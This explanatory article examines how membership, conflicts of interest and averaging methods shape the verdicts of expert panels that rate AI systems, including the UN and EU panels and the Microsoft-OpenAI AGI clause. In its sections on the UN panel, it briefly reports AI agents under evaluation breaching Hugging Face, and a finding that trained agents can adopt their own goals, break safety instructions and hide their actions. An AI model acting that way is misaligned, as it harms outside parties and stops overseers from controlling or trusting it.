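# Conflicts of interest and composition effects in expert panels that rate AI systems

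## Panels that rate AI systems and how membership can change their verdicts

A panel is any group of people whose separate or joint judgments are combined into a verdict or an estimate. Companies, governments and researchers use panels to judge what an AI system can do, how likely it is to cause harm, and whether its developer should release it. Many of these questions have no test that settles them, so organisers rely on people who know the field, such as AI researchers, biologists, security specialists and professional forecasters.

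Conflicts of interest and composition effects help describe how a different panel might have rated the same AI system differently. A conflict of interest is a circumstance that creates a risk that a secondary interest, such as money, will unduly influence a professional judgment. It does not imply that the judgment was biased. A composition effect is a change in a panel's result caused by a change in its membership, with no member changing their mind.

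### Five kinds of panel

Forecasting surveys are the most loosely organised kind of panel. A research group selects people, often researchers who have published at the main machine-learning conferences, and asks each of them separately for dates or probabilities, such as when AI will be able to do most jobs or how likely a catastrophe is this century. Some surveys run once, while others, like the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, poll their members repeatedly. The organisers choose whom to invite, but invitees choose whether to answer, so nobody fully controls the final membership. The organisers then report a summary number with a spread around it. No particular decision depends on that number, though officials, funders and companies cite it when they argue about how urgent the risks are.

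Structured expert elicitation is a more formal way to get probabilities or estimates from experts where data are lacking. A facilitator picks a small group, breaks a large question into smaller ones, and asks for a best guess and a range on each. In many versions, the experts then see one another's answers without names, discuss their reasons and answer again. The results usually go into a risk model. For example, a model of AI-assisted cybercrime might use the experts' estimate of the chance that an amateur gets past a particular security step, because nobody has measured it.

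Red teams and graders work with the AI system itself. Red teams deliberately probe it for harmful or faulty behaviour, before or after release, and graders score what it produces. The developer or its contractor normally picks the members of both. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a grading panel for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, both released in 2025. OpenAI invited subject-matter experts to try out biological scenarios they had devised on a version of the model trained to answer any request, even a harmful one. The experts then scored how much the model could help someone like themselves and how much it could help a less experienced novice. The novice score was a judgment about other people rather than a report of the experts' own experience. Both scores became part of the assessment for releasing the two systems.

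Outside evaluation teams are organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety methods. The developer usually chooses these teams too, since nobody can test an unreleased model without the developer's consent. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors (some decline), does not tie payment to the result, and reviews and approves what they publish. The findings inform release decisions and are summarised in the documents that accompany a new model. Some evaluators now work inside the company they evaluate. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed three weeks later, with redactions by Anthropic. Whether such teams are independent enough of the developers is disputed.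 Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026), written for the news site Axios, reported that some White House officials and AI executives see the existing groups as too closely tied to the top companies. METR has said that it takes no funding from the leading AI developers.

Official scientific panels set up by governments have public membership rules. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends 40 people for a three-year term on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests. Guterres reported more than 2,600 candidates in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, so about one in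 65 got a seat. The General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, according to the UN's account of the meeting. The United States voted against it, and the Inquirer reported that its delegate complained about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel.

The UN panel writes a nonbinding summary report each year for an annual meeting of governments and other interested parties. The report may inform policy but may not prescribe it. The panel also writes shorter briefs as needed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the panel's first brief, on a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI. Four days later, Ahmed's *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (2026) alleged that the panel had close ties to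 donors who had financed the companies it was assessing.

The European Union's panel has more direct power. The European Commission has named 60 experts to help enforce the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), at least 80 percent of them must come from the EU and a few closely associated European countries, no country may have more than three, and members must have no conflict of interest with a provider of AI models. By simple majority, or 31 votes if all 60 members vote, they can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" that a general-purpose model poses a risk at EU level. The Commission may then demand documents, run its own evaluations and request changes, and the alert can lead to extra legal duties for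 the provider. The European Commission's list of members includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, so the two panels' opinions would not be fully independent if they agreed.

### The Microsoft-OpenAI panel clause

For a time, a lot of money depended on a panel that had no named members. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". From 2019, the company's partnership with Microsoft, its largest outside backer, depended partly on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, because Microsoft's commercial rights covered only pre-AGI technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the companies tried to make the idea workable. According to one press report, a 2023 agreement tied AGI to systems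 able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors.

In October 2025 the companies moved the question to a panel. OpenAI (2025) announced, in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, that if it declared AGI, "an independent expert panel" would have to verify the declaration. Several terms depended on the answer:

- OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
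- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its position as sole cloud host for the interface through which other firms' software uses the models, would last until AGI.

A "yes" would have favoured OpenAI and a "no" would have favoured Microsoft, although Microsoft also stood to gain from a "yes" because it owned roughly 27 percent of OpenAI's for-profit arm. Only OpenAI could start the process.

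The two companies were to appoint the panel themselves. They did not disclose its members, its criteria or the definition of AGI it would apply, as The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out. These gaps matter because the choice of members can decide the verdict. For example, a panel of five might vote by majority on a system that can do nearly all office work but no physical work. Two members think that this meets the charter's definition and two think that it does not, though all four agree on every fact about the system. The fifth member's vote then decides where the money goes, and whoever appoints that member can learn a candidate's view of the definition in advance by reading what the candidate has published.

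The arrangement seems to have lasted six months. In February 2026 a joint statement on Microsoft's blog affirmed that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced amended terms in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*. Revenue-share payments to Microsoft now run through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence to models and products runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. The companies thus replaced a verdict that could be disputed with fixed dates that no experts need to verify. Willison read this as the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same. That is very probably right, but the April announcement does not mention AGI, the panel or the research rights, so the panel's end is inferred from the new terms.

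### Three routes from membership to verdict

Membership can change a result through selection, through stakes and through mutual influence.

The choice of members can shape a panel's verdict before any discussion begins, because people arrive with views. Which views get counted depends on who draws up the list of members or who responds. The EU panel draws at least four fifths of its members from one region, while the UN panel can have no more than two from any country. The two panels could answer the same question about the same model differently because of their membership alone.

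A member's stakes are what they could gain or lose from the verdict. These can be financial, such as a salary, shares or a research contract. They can also be intellectual, such as the standing of a view the member has defended in print for years. According to the UN's record, when the General Assembly appointed the UN panel, Ukraine's delegate objected to Russia's nominee, alleging a potential conflict of interest because the nominee managed a leading state-owned bank. The panel had not yet begun its work, so the objection was to the nominee's job rather than to any judgment they had made.

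Panel members can influence each other. Someone who has just seen a colleague's number tends to give an estimate closer to it (anchoring), and someone who thinks a colleague knows better may adopt that colleague's view (deference). At the same UN meeting, the British delegate urged the new members to agree on how they would handle disagreements and to publish the procedure. Without an agreed procedure, a member with a strong reputation could settle a disputed paragraph that a secret ballot would have left open.

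Selection, stakes and the influence of colleagues are hard to tell apart in a real panel, but each has its own test. If replacing a member changes the result, selection matters. If the same person would have judged differently with another employer, the cause is a stake or something else about the job. If the person would have answered differently alone, colleagues influenced the answer.

### Mean, median and response rate

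Most panels that produce numbers report an average, and the kind of average affects how much any one member counts. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted from lowest to highest. Suppose five people estimate the chance of some AI disaster at 1, 2, 5, 10 and 82 percent. The mean is 20 percent and the median is 5 percent. If someone who answers 12 percent replaces the most worried member, the mean drops to 6 percent and the median stays the same. The median therefore protects against one extreme member, but it also doesn't show that such a member exists, and it will still move if enough of the membership changes.

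The response rate is the share of invited people who answer. A low rate is a warning sign, but the results may still be accurate if the people who reply are similar to those who do not. If the two groups differ in ways that affect the answers, the results are skewed, which is called non-response bias. For example, suppose a survey invites 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 are worried about AI. If half of the worried researchers reply and one in eight of the others do, each group supplies 100 answers. The survey would have a response rate of 20 percent and would suggest that half the field is worried, when the true figure is one in five. Inviting ten times as many people would not help if each group's response rate stayed the same.

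### The missing answer key

The true figure in that example was known because it was made up. Many of the questions that AI panels face have no known answer yet, and this is the central difficulty in studying the panels. If economists put the risk of a catastrophe at 5 percent and AI engineers put it at 25 percent, the gap shows that the choice of group matters, but not which group is wrong or whether both are.

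The gap could also have several causes, which the survey results cannot distinguish. Suppose that staff at AI companies expect faster progress than academics do. The staff may know more because they have used models that the public has not seen. Their employer's interests may have influenced their judgment, which would be affiliation bias. Or people who already expected fast progress may have been more likely to take the job, in which case the employer did not change their views.

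Waiting to see which group is right yields only weak evidence. Suppose the 5 and 25 percent referred to a disaster before 2035, and 2035 arrives without one. The economists had given that outcome a 95 percent chance and the engineers 75 percent, so the evidence favours the economists by 95 to 75, or about 1.27 to 1. It would take ten such questions, all independent and all ending without a disaster, to reach odds of a little over ten to one. Policymakers cannot easily wait that long. The UN panel raised the same problem in its preliminary report of July 2026, saying that clear evidence may arrive too late to use, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

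Testing AI systems directly can answer some questions, such as whether a model completes a given hacking task. But concluding from such results that a system is safe still takes judgment, and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has called the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify safety. More data might not settle whether a system is AGI, even in principle, because people can agree on everything the system does and still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

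Researchers can still learn a good deal without an answer key. They can score panel members on questions that resolve within months, though skill at those may not carry over to questions about the 2040s. They can study older fields, such as medicine, where people eventually learned the truth about a drug. They can also run experiments in which they show a high number to a random half of a panel and a low number to the other half. If the two halves then give different estimates, the number influenced them, whatever the right answer was.

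## What counts as a conflict of interest

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine and has three parts: a primary interest, a secondary interest, and a risk that the secondary interest will unduly influence a professional judgment. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson set it out in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), and the US Institute of Medicine adapted it in *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009).

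The primary interest is whatever the judgment is meant to serve. For a doctor it is the patient's health, and for a member of an AI panel it is an accurate account of what a system can do and how dangerous it is. A secondary interest is anything else the person could gain or lose through the judgment, such as income, promotion or a friend's goodwill. Secondary interests are usually legitimate. A doctor's wish to earn a living, for example, is a problem only when it could have too much influence on a decision about treatment.

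The Institute of Medicine proposed judging how serious a conflict is by how likely the secondary interest is to sway the person and how much harm would follow. Influence is more likely when the interest is valuable, the relationship is long or close, or the person has a lot of discretion. Discretion is probably the biggest worry for AI panels. A grader who records whether a model completed a hacking task has little room to bias the result. A forecaster who estimates the chance that humans lose control of AI by 2040 could say 2 percent or 10 percent, and nobody could show today that either number was wrong. If the grader and the forecaster own the same number of shares in the developer, the forecaster's conflict is more serious.

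### Conflict, bias and appearance

A conflict of interest depends on someone's situation, whether or not their judgment is biased. An engineer who rates her employer's model as safe has a conflict even if her job didn't affect the rating and every outside tester agrees with her. A retired professor with no ties to any company can be biased without having a conflict, for example if he dislikes chatbots and underrates all of them. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, names conflict of interest and bias separately in its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, and warns that allegations of either can undermine a report however competent the panel is.

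A contract or share register can prove that a panellist has a conflict of interest. Proving that the panellist is biased requires knowing the right answer, or what the same person would have concluded without the conflict, and AI panels rarely know either. Most rules therefore target conflicts, which organisers can look for in advance. Because a conflict doesn't prove bias, finding one is a good reason to check a verdict more carefully but no reason to believe the opposite verdict.

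A perceived conflict is one that outsiders believe exists, whether or not it does. Ukraine, for example, objected to the Russian nominee for the UN panel. *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), reports that the Ukrainian delegate cited "available information" that the nominee managed a leading state-owned bank. The UN's *Panel Members* lists him as managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank and chair of Russia's national AI ethics commission. So the tie is real, though he seems to run one unit of the bank rather than all of it. In other cases there may be no tie, as when people assume that a professor still owns shares she sold years ago.

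Outsiders cannot tell a real conflict from an imagined one unless they can see what a panelist owns and who pays them. Even an imagined conflict can do damage, because a panel's report is only useful if governments trust it. Thompson therefore gave conflict-of-interest rules two purposes, to protect the judgment itself and other people's confidence in it.

### Kinds of tie

Pay is the easiest tie to see. An employee who signs a damaging verdict about their employer may risk a promotion or their job. The Council on Foreign Relations article *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* counted four UN panel members whose main post is at a big US technology firm, and noted that some of these firms have been accused of suppressing their employees' unfavourable research. Tony Oweke, who wrote the article, had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI.

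People can keep equity, meaning shares or options, after they leave a company. A former employee no longer answers to the company but still loses money if its share price falls. Research grants are less personal because a professor doesn't keep the money, but they pay for students and computing, and the lab may shrink if the company doesn't renew them. Such grants are common in AI because industry funds so much of the research. Maria Ressa, a journalist who co-chairs the UN panel, told the General Assembly in June 2026 that members had felt the pull of a heavily industry-funded field, according to an automatic transcript (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary*, 2026).

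The hope of a job with a developer is much harder to spot than shares in it, and can matter more. Suppose a panel member owns $100,000 of a developer's shares and expects a damaging verdict to cut their price by 5 percent, which would cost her $5,000. A colleague owns no shares, but he thinks he has a one in ten chance of a job there that would pay $200,000 a year more than his current one, and that a damaging verdict would end that chance. On average, the verdict would cost him $20,000 for each year he would have stayed in the job. A form that asks about current holdings would record her shares but not his job prospects.

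Outside evaluators usually need access to a developer's model as well as its money. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) notes that the companies largely control what gets assessed, who runs the tests and what becomes public, and identifies a potential conflict when the company pays for the evaluation. An evaluator who refuses payment can still have a conflict if a harsh report might mean losing access to the next model.

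A stake in a competitor gives a panel member an incentive to be harsh rather than lenient. The UN panel's first brief, on the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, involved conflicts in both directions. One member of the panel leads a Microsoft lab in Kenya, and Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of OpenAI's for-profit arm in late 2025. Two others work at Google DeepMind and Meta, which compete with OpenAI. All three therefore had a conflict of interest when the panel assessed OpenAI. These conflicts are not evidence about how the three behaved.

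Personal relationships can matter as much as money. A member's spouse may work at the developer, or a former student may lead its safety team. AI researchers tend to know one another, so a panel that excluded everyone with a friend at a leading company might struggle to find members who understand the systems.

The least direct financial tie is through a donor, as when a philanthropist who owns shares in an AI company funds a research institute that employs a panel member. The member gets nothing from the company and may not know what the donor owns. The tie can affect a verdict only if the donor cares about the verdict and the member worries about displeasing the donor. Both are less certain than an employee's interest in keeping a salary, so the risk is usually smaller. But a rule that covers only company money will miss this tie.

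### Intellectual conflict

A person has an intellectual conflict when their published views, career or community give them a stake in a conclusion. This can affect people on every side of the debate about AI. A scientist who has warned for years that AI could escape human control, and who runs an institute to prevent that, would lose standing if a panel found the risk negligible. A scientist who has written books arguing that language models are a dead end would be embarrassed by a finding that they are improving quickly. People with intellectual conflicts often have financial ones too, since the institute needs donors and the author sells books and talks.

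Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) raised a similar concern about the panel's July 2026 report in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They found that the report emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and covered the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause in much less depth. These priorities, they wrote, mirror the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members. Without questioning those members' integrity, they objected that the panel had not explained how it chose and ranked its topics, so readers could not tell whether the emphasis reflected the evidence or the panel's membership.

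Another critic of the report, Salvaggio (2026), argued in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that its definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems, and so obscures who is accountable for harm. A panel member with no financial tie could still favour such a definition because their field usually describes AI that way.

*The Vexing Problem of Guidelines and Conflict of Interest* (Guyatt et al., 2010) treats intellectual conflicts as seriously as financial ones on panels that write medical guidelines. It describes these intellectual conflicts as arising from academic work that could attach someone to a particular view, such as having run a study that bears directly on the recommendation under discussion. A researcher who has spent twenty years on a theory probably has more to lose from its failure than from losing a $500 speaking fee.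 Thompson's definition also doesn't limit secondary interests to money.

AI panels add another reason to count intellectual commitments as conflicts of interest. If the rules cover only ties to companies, organisers will fill the seats with academics and nonprofit staff, who have such commitments of their own. The rules would look neutral but change which views the panel contained. Kalkar and colleagues warn that independent evaluation is exposed to "industry and ideological capture".

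The best case against counting nonfinancial interests as conflicts is *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, by the health researchers Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy (2016). They argued that everyone has interests, and that calling all of them conflicts makes the real conflicts harder to manage. People can sell their shares or turn down a fee, but they cannot get rid of their convictions. Expertise also tends to produce opinions, so a panel of people with no view on AI risk would consist mostly of people who had never studied it. And if someone examined the evidence and concluded that the risk is high, it seems wrong to hold that conclusion against them when a panel asks for their judgment.

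A loose definition would also be easy to abuse, because anyone could disqualify opponents by pointing to what they have written. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* described something like this in Washington, where allies of the accelerationists, who want faster AI development, tried to show that Democratic staffers were unwittingly under the influence of AI sceptics and of effective altruists aligned with Anthropic. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI.) That accusation mixes ties to a company with shared beliefs, which need different evidence.

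The objections to using the term broadly are strong, especially against counting mere opinions as conflicts of interest, but they are weaker against counting stakes. One way to tell an opinion from a stake is to ask what would happen to the person if the panel reached the opposite conclusion. Someone who would only have to change their mind has an opinion, while someone whose institute would lose its purpose or whose best-known paper would look wrong has a stake, which can sway judgment much as money can.

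The stake is also usually narrower than the person's reputation suggests. For example, the UN panel's report relies on an estimate of how quickly the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling. A member who had produced that estimate would have an intellectual conflict over the paragraph that uses it, but not over the chapter on children's rights. It therefore seems best to recognise intellectual conflicts but treat them separately from financial ones, because organisers can't sensibly exclude people for having published as they can for owning shares. Kalkar and colleagues suggest also limiting the problem by not letting evaluators decide for themselves which risks deserve regulation.

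### The UN panel's rules

*Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN General Assembly resolution that founded the UN panel, defines conflicts broadly. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and this duty continues after appointment. UN employees cannot serve. But the resolution doesn't require the disclosures to be published, or specify who reviews them or what should happen when a member reports a conflict.

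Governments left these gaps partly because they could not agree. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel and nominating its experts, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Independence from big technology companies was much less controversial. The negotiators could not settle a longer list of principles, so they adopted a vague text. In the UN's scientific bodies on climate and biodiversity, an assembly of member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest, but the AI panel has no such assembly.

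The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended a stricter rule, under which the central expert committee would include only people with no direct ties to industry or government. This would have excluded quite a few of the eventual members. Besides the employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, the UN's biographies list a co-founder of the quantum and AI company Multiverse Computing, a founding partner of an AI services firm, and the chair of a Japanese government committee on AI strategy. The rule still would not have covered a donor with shares, since that tie is indirect.

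Selection took a few months, starting with an open call that ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew applications from more than 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Inquirer reported that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. They looked first for expertise, then for a mix of disciplines, regions and sexes. The resulting panel had 19 women and 21 men. The posts are unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, so members have to earn their living elsewhere, often from an organisation with an interest in AI.

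The same three UN bodies also supply staff to the panel's secretariat, which the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates. Oweke reports that governments had not wanted to give that office the job, partly because UN agencies compete with each other for mandates and donations. The UN says that the secretariat only supports the panel, and that the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings. The disclosure rules for members cannot reveal this kind of problem, because the interest belongs to an institution, not a member.

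The panel also has institutional ties to its donors, which are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector. Tucker and colleagues complained that the panel had named the donors without giving amounts or conditions. At the June briefing, Yoshua Bengio, the panel's other co-chair, asked member states to keep paying for its in-person meetings. The critics disclosed ties of their own. Virginia Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that first proposed the panel, and Tech Policy Press, the website that published the critique, has received grants from the Omidyar Network.

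Panel members ranked and chose the working groups they wanted to join, which Bengio described as a way to match people to their expertise. Every member could see every group's drafts and attend its meetings, which is a real safeguard. But letting members choose their groups makes those with a stake in a subject especially likely to write about it, since people tend to have stakes in what they know best.

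Ahmed's article of 25 September 2026 on the panel's alleged ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic also reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Disclosure rules exist to bring conflicts to light, so even if the UN did acknowledge some, it was not admitting that anyone's judgment was wrong. Deciding what to do next is harder for the UN, because the resolution has no step after disclosure.

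Whether a donor creates a conflict of interest also depends largely on what the donor gave and owns. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so some of its early funders made gifts and received no shares. A past gift might leave a donor with some loyalty to OpenAI but no money at risk. A donor who holds shares in Anthropic has a direct financial interest in how governments treat the company, and may also benefit from criticism of OpenAI.

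The brief on the OpenAI incident by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI shows little sign of a company-friendly slant. The panel found that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. That finding is bad for any company that uses such methods, and for its shareholders. If donors' investments influenced the brief, they did not make it favorable to these companies, though it could have been harsher without that influence. A critic could also argue that donors who fund AI safety research welcome alarming findings. Because a tie to donors can support either accusation, it cannot by itself show whether a verdict is wrong or in which direction.

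The UN rules cover "financial, professional and personal" ties, which include nearly every kind, but they depend on members to recognise their own conflicts. A member may not think to report a job they hope to get, or may not know what a donor owns. As of July 2026 the panel had published no individual declarations, according to Tucker and colleagues, so outsiders could not find omissions.

### The EU panel's rules

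By contrast, Article 68 of the European Union's AI Act requires every expert on the EU's scientific panel to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models. The experts must also publicly declare their interests, and the AI Office must set up procedures to manage and prevent potential conflicts. The European Commission created the panel through Implementing Regulation 2025/454.

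What counts as a conflict of interest for the EU panel depends almost entirely on the word "provider". Under the Act, a provider is roughly anyone who develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. This covers OpenAI and Google, but also a three-person start-up or a university that releases a free model. The UN panel includes the head of SEA-LION, an open-source language model from the research programme AI Singapore. If AI Singapore offered the model in Europe, its staff would probably be ineligible for the EU panel, even though their tie looks much less worrying than a salary from OpenAI.

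The definition is too narrow in other respects. An expert could pass the independence test while depending on an investment fund that owns a tenth of an AI company, or on a foundation whose founder holds shares in one, because neither the fund nor the foundation is a provider. Article 68 itself sets no minimum shareholding and no period after which a former job stops counting, so the Commission has to decide whether a professor who holds technology shares through a pension fund, or who left a company last year, is independent.

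The table below shows how the two sets of rules treat the main kinds of tie. Where an EU entry depends on how strictly the Commission reads "independence", it gives the most natural reading.

| Tie | UN panel | EU panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Salary from an AI developer | Allowed with disclosure, for up to two members per company | Not allowed |
| Shares in a developer | Allowed with disclosure | Probably not allowed if the holding is large |
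| Research grant from a developer | Allowed with disclosure | Unclear |
| Hoped-for job at a developer | Missed unless the member reports it | Probably missed |
| Need for continued access to models | Missed unless the member reports it | Unclear |
| Job at a competing developer | Allowed with disclosure | Not allowed, since the competitor is a provider too |
| Family member at a developer | Allowed with disclosure | Unclear |
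| Funding from a donor who holds AI shares | Missed if the member does not know or report it | Passes the independence test |
| Published views on AI risk | No restriction | No restriction |

Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer forms of AI, and one of the best-known scientists warning that AI could escape human control. The UN rules let him serve but require him to disclose the LawZero post. Under the EU rules, the post would be a problem only if LawZero became a provider by putting an AI system on the market or into service. Neither set of rules would bar him for his public warnings, or a prominent sceptic for their writings.

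## Evidence from medicine, science funding and auditing on whether ties change judgments

The EU keeps employees of AI providers off its scientific panel, while the UN lets them serve if they disclose the tie. Exclusion might be worthwhile just because it makes outsiders trust a panel more. But if the aim is more accurate verdicts, the case for excluding experts with conflicts of interest rests on four premises:

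1. Experts with ties judge differently from experts without them.
2. The ties cause the difference.
3. The difference takes the judgment further from the truth.
4. Excluding people with ties removes more bias than it loses in expertise.

The argument holds only if all four premises are true. If each premise has an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the whole argument has only a 41 percent chance. Few of the questions that AI panels face have known answers, so the best evidence comes from drug regulation, auditing and research funding.

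### Votes on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about new drugs, though it doesn't have to follow their advice. Researchers can compare the members' votes with the financial ties they disclose. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, threatened to sue the agency in 2001 for publishing too little about those ties, and more detailed disclosure rules took effect in January 2002. When the FDA surveyed committee members, over three quarters approved of more disclosure in each of six financial categories.

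In a 2006 study, Peter Lurie of Public Citizen and four colleagues used the disclosures to examine 221 committee meetings held from 2001 to 2004. They found that 28 percent of members and voting consultants had disclosed a conflict, most often consulting work, a research contract or grant, or an investment. Thirty percent of the investments were worth more than $25,000. Only 1 percent of committee members recused themselves.

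Members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for the drug under review. Managed Healthcare Executive (2006), a trade magazine, gave the relative risk for any conflict as 1.1, so if half of the members without conflicts vote for a drug, about 55 percent of those with conflicts do. Lurie and colleagues wrote that "such a level of bias would never be tolerated in a jury". But when they compared whole meetings rather than individual voters, they found no significant link between how many members had conflicts and how the vote went.

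They also recounted the votes without the conflicted members. The margin became less favourable to the drug at most meetings, but the majority never switched sides. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*, the agency's supporters took this as proof that its conflict-of-interest policies were working. The recount probably understates the influence of conflicted members, because it removes their votes but not any sway they had over colleagues who heard them speak. For example, a respected specialist who praises a drug may persuade several others to vote for it.

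The difference the study found is hard to attribute to money. The link was statistically significant for conflicts of any kind and for ties to competing companies, but not for ties to the company whose drug was under review. A member with a stake in a competitor would usually gain if the drug failed, yet these members leaned towards approving it. Perhaps doctors who work with industry tend to favour new drugs, whoever makes them, and would have voted much the same way without the fees.

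*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used a larger sample of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It separated members with ties to one company from members with ties to several. The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of a yes vote among members with a given tie to the odds among members with none. The odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. The last column of the table converts each ratio into a percentage for a question on which members without ties split evenly. The "sponsor" is the company seeking approval.

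| Member's ties | Odds ratio | p-value | Members voting for the sponsor, if 50% of those without ties do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 | 60% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 54% |
| On an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 83% |

An exclusive tie would plausibly matter more, because a doctor who advises five companies has less to lose by annoying one of them, and a verdict that hurts one client may help another. But the evidence for this difference is weaker than it looks. The gap between 1.49 and 1.16 is small enough to be chance, based on an estimate from the p-values. The advisory board result is more convincing, although the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 15.

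These effects would rarely change an outcome, because they matter only when the committee is almost evenly split. On average, 13 or 14 people voted on each question. If two of them had ties only to the sponsor, those ties would add about 0.2 votes in the sponsor's favour. If one of them sat on the sponsor's advisory board, that tie would add about a third of a vote.

Pham-Kanter's data also can't show whether the tie or the opinion came first. Companies choose their advisers, and a company that wants advice on a heart drug is likely to ask cardiologists who already think the drug is promising. Those cardiologists might well have voted for it without the tie.

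Other studies of FDA committees are inconclusive. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* reports a weak positive link between conflicts and votes for approval when conflicts are defined narrowly, as the FDA does, but a significant negative link when they are defined more broadly. Members' characteristics, such as their level of expertise, explained their votes better than either measure of conflict. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and called the evidence on members' votes mixed.

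Gentilini and colleagues found a much stronger pattern among members of the public who spoke at the meetings. The odds of favourable testimony were 3 to 6 times as high for speakers with financial conflicts as for other speakers. Self-selection might account for much of this gap, because speakers volunteer and a company can encourage its supporters to come.

The disclosures also miss some ties. FDA committees include a patient representative and a consumer representative, who often work with advocacy groups. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, noted that the FDA has paid less attention to conflicts that arise when drug companies fund those groups. (Kanter is the same researcher as Pham-Kanter.) If these studies count some members with indirect ties as free of conflicts, they will tend to underestimate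 the effect of ties.

The first premise looks true for people close to a single company and doubtful for everyone else. Voting records can't establish the second premise, because the ties were not randomly assigned.

### How a role changes private beliefs

Researchers can assign ties at random in a laboratory. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) did so in three experiments, reported in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, to test whether taking someone's side changes what people privately believe or only what they say.

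Their first experiment involved 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms. Each auditor read five made-up cases in which a company had used aggressive accounting and the rules gave no clear answer. Half were told that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those told they worked for the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time and the others 21 percent, a statistically significant difference. Nobody earned anything by approving the accounts. The auditors also had reasons to be careful. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title.

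The second experiment put 112 members of the public in groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent. Everyone read the same information about a company for sale. The agents first advised their clients on what the company was worth. Then each agent, instructed to be as impartial as possible, gave the experimenter a valuation that the clients never saw. An agent earned an extra $3 if this valuation came within $3 million of $14 million, the figure set by a panel of eight accounting and finance professors.

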